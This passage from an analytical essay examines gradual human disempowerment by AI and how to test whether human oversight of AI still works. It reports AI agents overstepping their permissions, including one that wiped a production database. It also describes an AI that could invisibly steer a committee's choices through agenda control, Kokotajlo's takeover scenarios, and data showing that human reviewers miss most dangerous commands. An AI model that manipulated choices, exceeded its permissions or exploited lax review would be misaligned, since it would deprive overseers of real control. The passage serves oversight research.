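These loops can run in either direction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people start with money, votes and cultural influence, and could use each to protect the others. It argues that as long as humans do most of the spending, they decide which films, ideas and companions find a market, and that people who fall for harmful content tend to do visibly badly, while others copy those who are doing well. Kulveit replies that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. His example is anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States but are run by people in India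 and Pakistan with almost no economic power. Bales does not count shaping people's preferences as disenfranchisement, since people still make the decisions, but thinks it raises similar problems.

Neither side has measured how strong these loops are. There is good evidence that power in one area can be used to gain power in another, but that evidence long predates AI and does not show whether the balance of power will shift toward humans or AI.

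### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026, Czech Academy of Sciences) offers the most developed criticism of gradual scenarios. It argues that they leave out the mechanisms by which societies respond to technology. In these scenarios, all feedback makes matters worse, and people either notice nothing or notice and do nothing while institutions slide towards catastrophe.

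Jedlička argues that how people respond to a technology depends on what they believe it is doing to them, even when they are wrong. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if poor management was the real cause. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data that companies train models on, and in 2023 American film and television writers went on strike partly over its use. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people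 who have lost work or independence because of it.

He also doubts that the outcome would be the same worldwide. The United States, the European Union and China differ in their laws, welfare systems and tolerance of dissent, so each may adopt AI at its own pace and for its own purposes. Expecting a threshold might even prevent it. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval that people bring about because they believe a decisive technological breakthrough is near. Such an upheaval could stop the breakthrough or change its direction.

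Jedlička is right that the original argument says little about resistance. But resistance would not necessarily succeed. By his own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a failed revolt can entrench the order it attacked. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolution briefly, and expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make it much harder.

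Timing is also a problem. The writers could win limits on AI use because the studios still needed them. If the first premise is correct, resistance works best while institutions depend on people, which is also when the danger looks most remote. Jedlička's mechanisms make a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but they also make it very important that people object in time.

### When would it be too late?

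The final premise is that people could not undo the change. Control might stay lost for several reasons, such as the disappearance of human skills. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters that a gradual danger gives people time to watch it develop, understand it better and respond, perhaps with the help of AI. It might therefore make sense to leave most of the work on the problem until later, when people will know more.

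That advice assumes people could tell how far disempowerment had gone. In relative disempowerment, incomes and national output might rise throughout, so the usual figures would not reveal it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people had given up their authority. It adds that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open question.

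In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who try to predict when AI will take control of the world should instead predict the *point of no return*, the day on which people trying to reduce the danger lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come well before a takeover, just as the captain of a loaded oil tanker, which needs several kilometres to stop, can lose the chance to avoid a reef well before the ship hits it.

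Kokotajlo gives three examples, and in all of them humans still hold every office. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI but keeps it confined because nobody knows how to give it safe aims. Competitors are about to build their own and there is no time to convince them of the risk, so the outcome is settled even if the AI takes years to conquer anything. In the second, many limited AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that a political movement to restrain them no longer has any chance, although it might have succeeded earlier. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the danger seriously.

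These examples show how people could lose influence without an AI becoming their ruler. The threshold would then be much harder to see, because it could be crossed without any newsworthy event.

Critics of the idea reply that there is no single day after which it is too late to act. People lose influence continuously, and how much they keep depends on what they are able and willing to do. For example, it might be too late to stop a technology with voluntary guidelines but not too late to stop it with a treaty. The point of no return therefore depends on which group is acting and what remedies it has, and the group can delay that point by finding better ones.

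Kokotajlo concedes some of this in the essay, writing that control might fade over several years and that the process may have begun years ago. In reply to critics, he explained that he measures the loss against the influence a group has now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. People can use this definition to avoid planning around influence they will have lost by the time they need it. But it also puts the point of no return in the future for anyone who still has influence to lose. Anyone who claims that society has already crossed a threshold therefore has to measure from an earlier date and specify it.

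### Can gradual change produce a sharp threshold?

A gradual process can still have a tipping point. Researchers at MIT have built an economic model in which this happens to knowledge. When AI agents give people accurate answers, people have less reason to learn things themselves. What each person learns also adds to general knowledge that the whole community uses, so when individuals study less, everyone eventually has less to draw on. In the model, moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the damage to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better answers.

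Maintaining knowledge takes constant effort, and this creates a critical level. A community can sustain its knowledge above that level but not below it, even though nothing dramatic happens at the crossing. The result shows that sharp thresholds are possible in principle, but not where a real community stands.

Even if sharp thresholds exist, society as a whole might not have one. A hospital could pass a tipping point when its last doctor who can read scans unaided retires, while a court in the same city is still far from one. If thousands of institutions reached their limits in different years, society would change gradually. It would change suddenly only if many of them reached their limits together, for example because they all relied on the same few AI models.

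### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, try to make the change measurable. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences and judgments into collective decisions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). They use it to ask which sets of a group's members can settle a matter, and how many of those members are human.

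A *decisive coalition* is a set of members whose agreement is enough to settle the group's choice. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive once any member left. Under majority rule in a committee of five, any three members form a minimal coalition. Any four members are also decisive, but their coalition is not minimal, because the other three would still be decisive if one left.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring three things: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small a minimal coalition can be, and who belongs to minimal coalitions. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. *Disenfranchisement* means fewer humans take part in the decision. *AI enfranchisement* means AI systems gain a say in it. *Agenda control* means AI shapes which options reach the people who formally decide.

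The committee of five is a hypothetical example. It has ten minimal coalitions, since there are ten ways to choose three of its five members. Suppose AI systems replace its human members one at a time.

| AI members | Human members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When an AI takes the first of the five seats, it removes six of the ten possible three-member majorities made up only of humans. With two AI members, the three remaining humans can still pass anything they all agree on, but if one dissents, the other two need an AI member's vote. Once a third AI member joins, the humans can no longer pass anything by themselves, and the AI members can pass anything they all agree on without human votes. Each replacement changes one seat, but the third has a different kind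 of effect from the first two, so in this small case a gradual process has an exact threshold.

Throughout the example a minimal coalition has three members, so the measure of size stays the same. It changes if the committee loses two humans and nobody replaces them. Two members can then decide everything, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, all of them human. A committee can also keep every human and still dilute their power. If two AI systems join the five humans, a majority becomes four out of seven, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are entirely human.

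Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as war, democratic government and critical infrastructure. If every decisive coalition had to include at least one human, the committee of five could have two AI members, but not three. It could have only one if humans had to form the majority of every decisive coalition.

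The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has one member, that member is a dictator. People monitoring the change can use this end state as a fixed point to measure from, but to tell whether AI has taken over, they also need to know who is in the coalition, not only how many coalitions there are. A human dictator satisfies the condition. So does a committee that requires unanimity, because its only decisive coalition is the whole committee, even though every member can block every decision.

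### An AI that never votes

Agenda control is harder to detect. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it "practically invisible" because people do not know about the options an AI has left out. He expects no dramatic moment when control passes to AI. Decisions would seem to get easier, and people might even be relieved, until AI had shaped every option they saw.

Suppose the committee has five human members again, and they must choose one of a hundred sites for a new hospital. They don't have time to study every site, so an AI system picks three and the members vote on those. The AI has no vote, so all ten minimal coalitions are made up of humans, with three members each as before, and nothing has changed if one counts only who votes.

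To see how much power the AI has, suppose also that the members would agree on a ranking of all hundred sites if they studied them. If the AI shows them the best three, they will choose the same site they would have chosen after studying all hundred. If it picks three at random, the best of these would rank about 25th on average. The AI could also get the 98th site chosen by presenting it with the 99th and the 100th, since all five members would then vote for it. It could get any site chosen this way except the two worst, and the record would show that the members voted freely and unanimously.

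Real committees disagree more than this one, which would make the AI's task harder. The members could also protect themselves with little effort by asking to see a few rejected sites or adding one of their own. Whether they do so depends on having the time and knowledge to suspect that something is missing, as it does for the recruiter with 390 unread applications.

People controlled agendas long before AI. Civil servants decide which policies reach a minister, and estate agents decide which houses a buyer visits. An AI that drew up the list of sites would probably take this power from an official, not from the committee. The committee might be better off with the AI if the official had been lazy or corrupt. But if every committee in the country used the same system, they would all share its blind spots, like the banks with a common credit score.

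### What the count leaves out

Even without AI, a voter's power can differ from their share of the votes. *Weighted Committee Games* (2018) considers groups in which some members have more votes than others. If three shareholders have six, five and two votes, any two of them form a majority, so on a yes-or-no question the smallest has as much power as the largest. But if they choose among three candidates, the one with the most votes wins, and each shareholder backs a different candidate, then the shareholder with six votes decides the outcome. Counting coalitions on yes-or-no questions can therefore miss power that appears when there are more options.

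The count also treats members as independent. Two copies of the same AI model on the committee would probably vote together nearly every time, so they would need only one human vote to win, while the three humans would all have to agree to win without them. The count also treats a member who always follows an AI's advice as a human vote. In both cases, the numbers could overstate human influence.

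Many of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe happen where nobody votes, such as in labour markets and cultures, which have no list of members. Moon and Boudreaux say that their measures apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, but someone would first have to work out who can decide what, and in a market this could be as difficult as the original problem. The count also leaves out strikes, protests and the option of leaving, the sources of human influence that Jedlička thought gradual scenarios neglected. It doesn't measure whether people like the results either, and a committee with three AI members might choose better hospital sites than five humans would.

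The most important omission for a threshold is the power to change the rules. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) treats a constitution as a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary business and another for amending either rule. Suppose the committee of five decides ordinary matters by majority but needs four votes to expel a member. If one member is an AI, the four humans can expel it if they all agree. With two AI members, the three humans can still outvote them on ordinary matters, but they can't expel either one without an AI's vote. The humans therefore lose the power to reverse the arrangement before they lose their majority, which happens when a third AI joins. However, if a parliament can dissolve the committee and appoint another, people could take the decision back even from a committee made up entirely of AI systems.

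## What evidence would tell an early stage from a crossed threshold?

Members of a committee that includes an AI can count seats to find out whether the humans could still expel it. Most institutions have no seats to count, so evidence about whether people could take a decision back from AI has to be indirect. Such evidence helps only if the two hypotheses predict different results. People who try to take a decision back should succeed with tolerable disruption if AI is at an early stage, and fail even when they try hard if it has crossed a threshold. The most often quoted figures don't record such attempts.

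### Why the usual figures settle little

The share of firms using AI does not show whether a threshold has been crossed. If 90 percent of banks used AI to score loans, their officers might treat the score as a second opinion or might always follow it. A low share would not rule out a crossed threshold either, since a few firms that used AI to run the payment system could create a dependence on it that nobody could undo.

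The share of work that AI does is more relevant, because it measures displacement. But people can hand over nearly all the work on a project and still choose its aim and be able to cancel it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text that some 10,000 AI agents produced when OpenAI used them to solve a famous problem about fluid flow. On a project like that, AI will do vastly more of the work than people, regardless of who chose the problem or who could have stopped the agents.

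Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, are evidence only that AI can do the work, and imperfect evidence even of that. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real research hard, such as unclear aims and coordination between projects. New models also quickly reach the top of the scale, after which the scores stop being informative.

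Job losses are no better as evidence. British and American employment statistics showed little sign of AI in early 2026, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, but one expert quoted there cautioned that such statistics describe what happened months earlier. Even up-to-date figures would fit both hypotheses, because a bank could dismiss half its loan officers and leave the rest in control of lending, or keep them all and have them approve whatever the AI recommends.

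### Six tests

It is more informative to watch what happens when somebody tries to exercise control.

| Test | Early stage predicts | Crossed threshold predicts | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people catch errors planted among an AI's proposals? | They catch most, or do so once they have more time and training | They miss most, and more time and training don't help | Share of planted errors they reject, and share of sound proposals they reject |
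| Do they have the time and information to disagree? | Managers can slow the work when reviewers fall behind | Slowing down would do intolerable harm, or nobody could follow the evidence anyway | Time spent per case against the time a careful review takes; gaps in the records |
| Who chooses the options? | People can add workable options and sometimes choose them | People can no longer produce workable options themselves | A separate group draws up options without AI; compare the final choices |
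| Who sets and changes the goals? | People change a goal and the decisions follow | Decisions stay the same, or people can only pick goals the system already serves | Order a change and time how long it takes to show |
| Can people stop the system and do the work themselves? | Work continues, at a higher cost | Essential work fails, or people dare not stop the system | Switch-off drills of realistic length |
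| Can those harmed get a decision reversed? | Somebody with authority corrects wrong decisions | Nobody has the authority or knowledge to correct them | Appeals against decisions known to be wrong |

The predictions for a crossed threshold are deliberately hard to satisfy. A bank has displaced its officers if they miss planted errors, have no time to disagree and see only the options that software picked. But the bank may still be at an early stage, because its managers could hire more staff, extend deadlines or ask for longer lists of options. The failures would be evidence of a crossed threshold only if such repairs didn't work or nobody could afford to try them.

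The agency that screens American air passengers tests its staff by displaying fictional guns and explosives on the X-ray images of real bags and recording whether they notice, according to a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. American clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results the examiner knows but they don't. Pistillo and colleagues recommend similar tests for people who review the work of AI agents. They note that scores probably overstate everyday performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests should record what reviewers do as well as what they notice, since experts in *EduPanel* (2026) often recognised planted errors in an AI's ratings without changing their own ratings.

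To find out whether reviewers have enough time, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how long they typically take with how long they are allowed, and checking whether the records they worked from were complete. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that disagreements can be counted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should have to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Measurements from an ordinary week can be misleading, though, because an incident can sharply increase the workload. If an AI company's staff can examine about 50 suspicious cases a week and an incident produces 5,000, clearing them will take nearly two years.

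Even reviewers with plenty of time may be choosing from a list that somebody else drew up. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) warns that keeping the final decision may not be enough if the reasoning is already built into what the person reviews. In the hospital example, officials could have a second team choose three sites without AI every tenth time and see whether the committee prefers one of those. An experimenter could also secretly instruct the AI to favour one option. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people then chose that option 86 percent of the time, which should be compared with how often they would have chosen it anyway.

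The test of who sets the goals depends mostly on timing. If a bank's board votes to lend more to new businesses and the loans change only two years later, the board still sets the goal, but slowly. A fast response can also mislead if the board has learned to ask only for what the software can deliver, so an observer would also want to know which goals the board considered and dropped, and why. For AI agents that do research, Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much computing power the agents are allowed to use on experiments they choose themselves.

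Switching an AI system off tests whether an alternative exists, but the result depends on how many institutions do it at once. A hospital that turns off its scan-reading software for a day can borrow doctors from the next town. If every hospital turned its software off at once, there might be nobody to borrow. So even if local drills succeed, a whole country might be unable to go back to working without the software.

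People outside the institution need a separate test, because a bank can be in full control of a system that treats applicants badly. The number of appeals is a poor measure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may not appeal because they don't know how or fear the consequences, so few appeals could mean that decisions are good or that the procedure is hopeless. The paper recommends also checking how long appeals take, how often they succeed, whether the same error recurs and whether a different person reviews the case. A regulator could also file appeals against decisions it already knows are wrong.

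### An example with 1,000 proposals

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to patients' medication in a month, and five of them are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects those five and approves the rest. A hurried reviewer catches only one of the five. A third reviewer reads nothing and rejects five proposals at random to look diligent. The hospital then plants 50 more dangerous proposals, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients.

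| Reviewer | Approval rate on the 1,000 | Dangerous proposals caught | Likely result on 50 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99.5% | 5 of 5 | 50 caught (100%) |
| Hurried | 99.9% | 1 of 5 | About 10 caught (20%) |
| Random | 99.5% | Almost certainly none | Probably none caught |

The careful and hurried reviewers' approval rates differ by 0.4 percentage points, which a manager could easily put down to chance, but their results on planted errors differ fivefold. The random reviewer has the same approval rate as the careful one but a 97.5 percent chance of letting all five dangerous proposals through.

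The hospital needs a fair number of planted errors to learn much. With only five, a reviewer who catches 55 percent of dangerous proposals would catch all five about one time in twenty. With 20, a reviewer would have to catch about 86 percent to have the same chance of catching them all. The hospital also has to count how many sound proposals each reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

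### What a low override rate means

Boudreaux, in RAND's interview, suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority has become. He cares more about the trend than any single figure. But the override rate can fall either because the AI has improved or because staff have stopped reading its proposals. If the hospital's AI improved until only one proposal in 1,000 was dangerous, the careful reviewer's approval rate would rise to 99.9 percent, the same as the hurried reviewer's rate before the improvement. A manager who watched the approval rate climb from 99.5 to 99.9 percent over a year could not tell which had happened.

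*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate, measured separately. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. The comparison would expose a hurried reviewer who rejects 0.1 percent of proposals when 0.5 percent are dangerous, but not a reviewer who rejects 0.5 percent at random.

More overrides are not always better. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts human intervention as a source of risk that oversight should itself reduce. A doctor who often replaces good doses with bad ones exercises control in one sense, but patients would be safer if the doctor intervened less.

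Asking reviewers whether they feel in control would not resolve the ambiguity. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it while most of the agents insisted they had relied on their professional judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing its hidden defects.

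### Could a threshold hide itself?

Whoever plants an error must know what an error looks like. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which very accurate AI erodes shared knowledge. In that model, a community that fell below the critical level would also have lost some of the knowledge it needed to recognise the fall. A hospital with no doctor who could read scans unaided would have to ask an AI to write and mark the test. If that AI missed the same errors as the one under test, the staff could score well while those errors reached patients.

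Institutions can partly guard against this by keeping old cases that experts settled before AI arrived and reusing them every few years. They can also track outcomes that anyone can recognise, such as deaths or unpaid loans, although these arrive late and have many causes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-term studies, or methods like those used in time-series forecasting, might reveal a loss of human influence before its worst effects. The early part of the trend would be the most useful, because people could still interpret it.

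Missing evidence is not a sign that the threshold has been crossed. If a claim fits every possible observation, no observation can support it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in an argument for permanent disempowerment needs separate evidence. Evidence that people have handed over authority is easy to find, but it does not establish the later steps.

If a hospital's doctors catch planted errors and can run a ward for a week without the software, that is good evidence that the individual hospital has not crossed a threshold. An untested hospital lacks this evidence, but that doesn't show that it has crossed one.

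### Decisions that averages hide

People can make most of an institution's decisions and still have lost the ones that matter most. Suppose AI leads every task in one of a company's ten research projects and a fifth of the tasks in each of the others. If the projects are equally large, the company will report that AI leads 28 percent of its research, which hides the project where people lead nothing. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting such projects separately. They also want AI companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, plant flawed proposals among those decisions, and disclose any case in which an AI made a reserved decision.

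The most important decisions are hard to test this way because they are rare. A company that makes four a year, and plants one flawed proposal for each, will need five years to plant 20. By then it will probably have changed both its AI and its staff. It could run simulated decisions more often, but people who know that nothing is at stake may read more or less carefully than usual. For rare decisions, a detailed reconstruction of who proposed what, and who could have refused, may be more informative than any measured rate.

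### Who carries out such measurements?

Moon and Boudreaux write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Besides their count of decisive coalitions, they recommend evaluations of how AI affects human agency, long-term monitoring, and checks on whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. In June 2026 Boudreaux said RAND was still developing what he calls *agency audits*, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Auditors would also have to visit the organisations that use the model, because one hospital may treat it as a second opinion while another lets it settle every case.

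A few places already have rules on minimum human participation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Canada's directive on automated decisions as requiring a human to make the final decision in federal systems at the two highest levels of impact. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand, override and stop them. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for one large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for another to August 2028. Until then, whether a human can actually step in depends mainly on contracts between companies.

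Enforcement will also depend on what inspectors look for. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist confirms that staff have been trained and warned about trusting AI too much, and that a stop button exists. The hurried reviewer's hospital could pass. An empirical test would measure whether staff detect bad outputs and correctly override them, but it needs specialists, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may have to be repeated after every software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and testing where the answers are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss workplaces where staff review poorly despite excellent paperwork.

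In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published what it had learned from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to A&O Shearman, it found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The regulator's draft guidance, as Burges Salmon summarises it, treats human involvement as meaningful only if the person reviews the decision while it can still be changed, has the power to change it, understands the system and considers the relevant facts. A recruiter who never opens the other 390 applications would probably not meet that standard.

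At the AI companies, Apollo Research has planted failures in records of agents' work to see what the automated monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo say that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

Long-term tracking is rarer still. *Who's in Charge?*, an early attempt, examined real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people were giving up their own judgement, such as using an AI's script word for word in a personal decision. In data from users' feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, but the researchers could not say why. The rise could have come from changes in the AI, in its users or in who chose to leave feedback.

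To separate these explanations, researchers need measurements from before people began to rely on AI. A hospital that plans to introduce AI next year could first record how many errors its doctors catch in one another's prescriptions, because it can't collect that figure after they have worked with the AI for several years.

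## Does a person who approves what an AI proposes still decide?

Coding agents provide unusually good evidence on this question because their users have to approve or reject actions so often. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default, it showed the user each command and waited for a yes or no before running it, so the user formally decided every step. A planted error can show whether the user also decided in practice, and Anthropic has tried this on more than a thousand people.

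### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

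Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. Anthropic tested *auto mode*, in which an automated classifier checks each action instead of the user, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. People rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier would have allowed.

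| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person check whatever the classifier let through would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. Testers rejected about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of the dangerous ones it missed. This suggests that people were less likely to catch the commands for which their review was most needed, though the 5 percent represents only six cases.

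Anthropic sells Claude Code and had reason to want this result, since an agent that stops less often gets more work done. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because they lost nothing if files vanished from a practice project, but people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in the experiment, which makes both scores harder to judge. So 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often a developer would stop an agent from damaging a real company's database. The artificial setting is a less likely explanation for the decline from 17 to 5 percent, because it was equally artificial throughout, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

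People supervise AI better in some conditions than in others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves, some left this to an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Those who set rules blocked the least overreach, about 40 percent. Those who reviewed each action themselves blocked roughly 60 percent, slightly more than the automated reviewer, though the difference could be due to chance.

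These people probably did so much better than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 prompts, the prompts described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. In ordinary coding nearly every request is harmless, so a user who reads carefully almost always finds nothing to refuse.

The participants who set rules could have settled most questions in advance by choosing "allow" or "never". For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose "ask", which returned the decision to them when the action came up. They then explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Deciding case by case gave them less protection than either alternative.

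### Steps and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. That rate alone shows little, since most commands are safe. But Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of those plans, so they are evidently still willing to disagree with it.

One likely reason is that a plan tells them more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, the least informative form such a request can take. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts show commands rather than their effects on the user's files. In 105 of the 290 reports it examines, inadequate review by the user contributed to the problem. In 80 of these the user had let the agent take any action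 without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

To judge a plan, the user also mainly has to know what they want, whereas judging a command requires knowing what it will do, which the agent can often predict better than the user. Agents propose plans rarely, and before any work has been done that a rejection would waste.

Users who reject plans are not necessarily good at reviewing them. Reading a plan may make a user realise that they wanted something else, which is a good use of a plan but does not show that they would notice a flawed one. Anthropic's experiment did not test this, because it planted dangerous commands rather than flawed plans. An agent can also depart from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If they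 then approve the individual steps without reading them, they will not learn of a departure until they examine the finished work.

Many developers do examine what an AI proposes, though less closely as time passes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code.

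Better code could explain some of this, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. But if the agents had simply improved, one would expect approval to rise with the calendar date, and it hardly did. It rose instead with each reviewer's own experience. The submissions had not become smaller either. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

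Developers' own accounts fit this picture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Yet 73.9 percent said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 69.2 percent said they interrupted or redirected agents at work, and 76.6 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. People tend to overstate their own diligence, and the share who said they read requests carefully is much higher than the 13.6 percent of testers who caught a dangerous command.

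Users of coding agents have therefore largely lost control of single steps, but they keep some control of the plan and the result. Many managers are in the same position and do not mind. The arrangement works as long as a later review can repair the damage from any single step, but it fails in cases like that of the company whose agent wiped its production database.

### An automated check becomes the default

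On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans. In late October, it announced the same change for most other Claude apps on those plans. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt, and when a classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user.

Even without auto mode, many users did not review every action. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62 percent of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This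 comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the task was, and an AI model graded the harm.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims, and would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. Safety would then depend less on human or automated judgement of individual actions.

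Auto mode is a clear case of displacement, since a machine now determines which actions are too dangerous to run, which was supposed to be the user's job. It is also delegation, because users can return to manual approval or add rules about what the agent must never do, and the program goes back to asking them after repeated blocks. But people tend to keep default settings, so in most sessions Anthropic will now decide which actions are acceptable and which are dangerous.

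Some users have kept particular decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every comment on a colleague's code before it goes out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. At Garner Health, a manager has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. People will probably read more carefully if they approve ten important actions a week instead of hundreds of trivial ones, but nobody in these accounts tested this by planting an error.

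### Watching instead of approving

Someone who no longer approves each step can still watch the agent and stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that many users do this. New Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, cutting short around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

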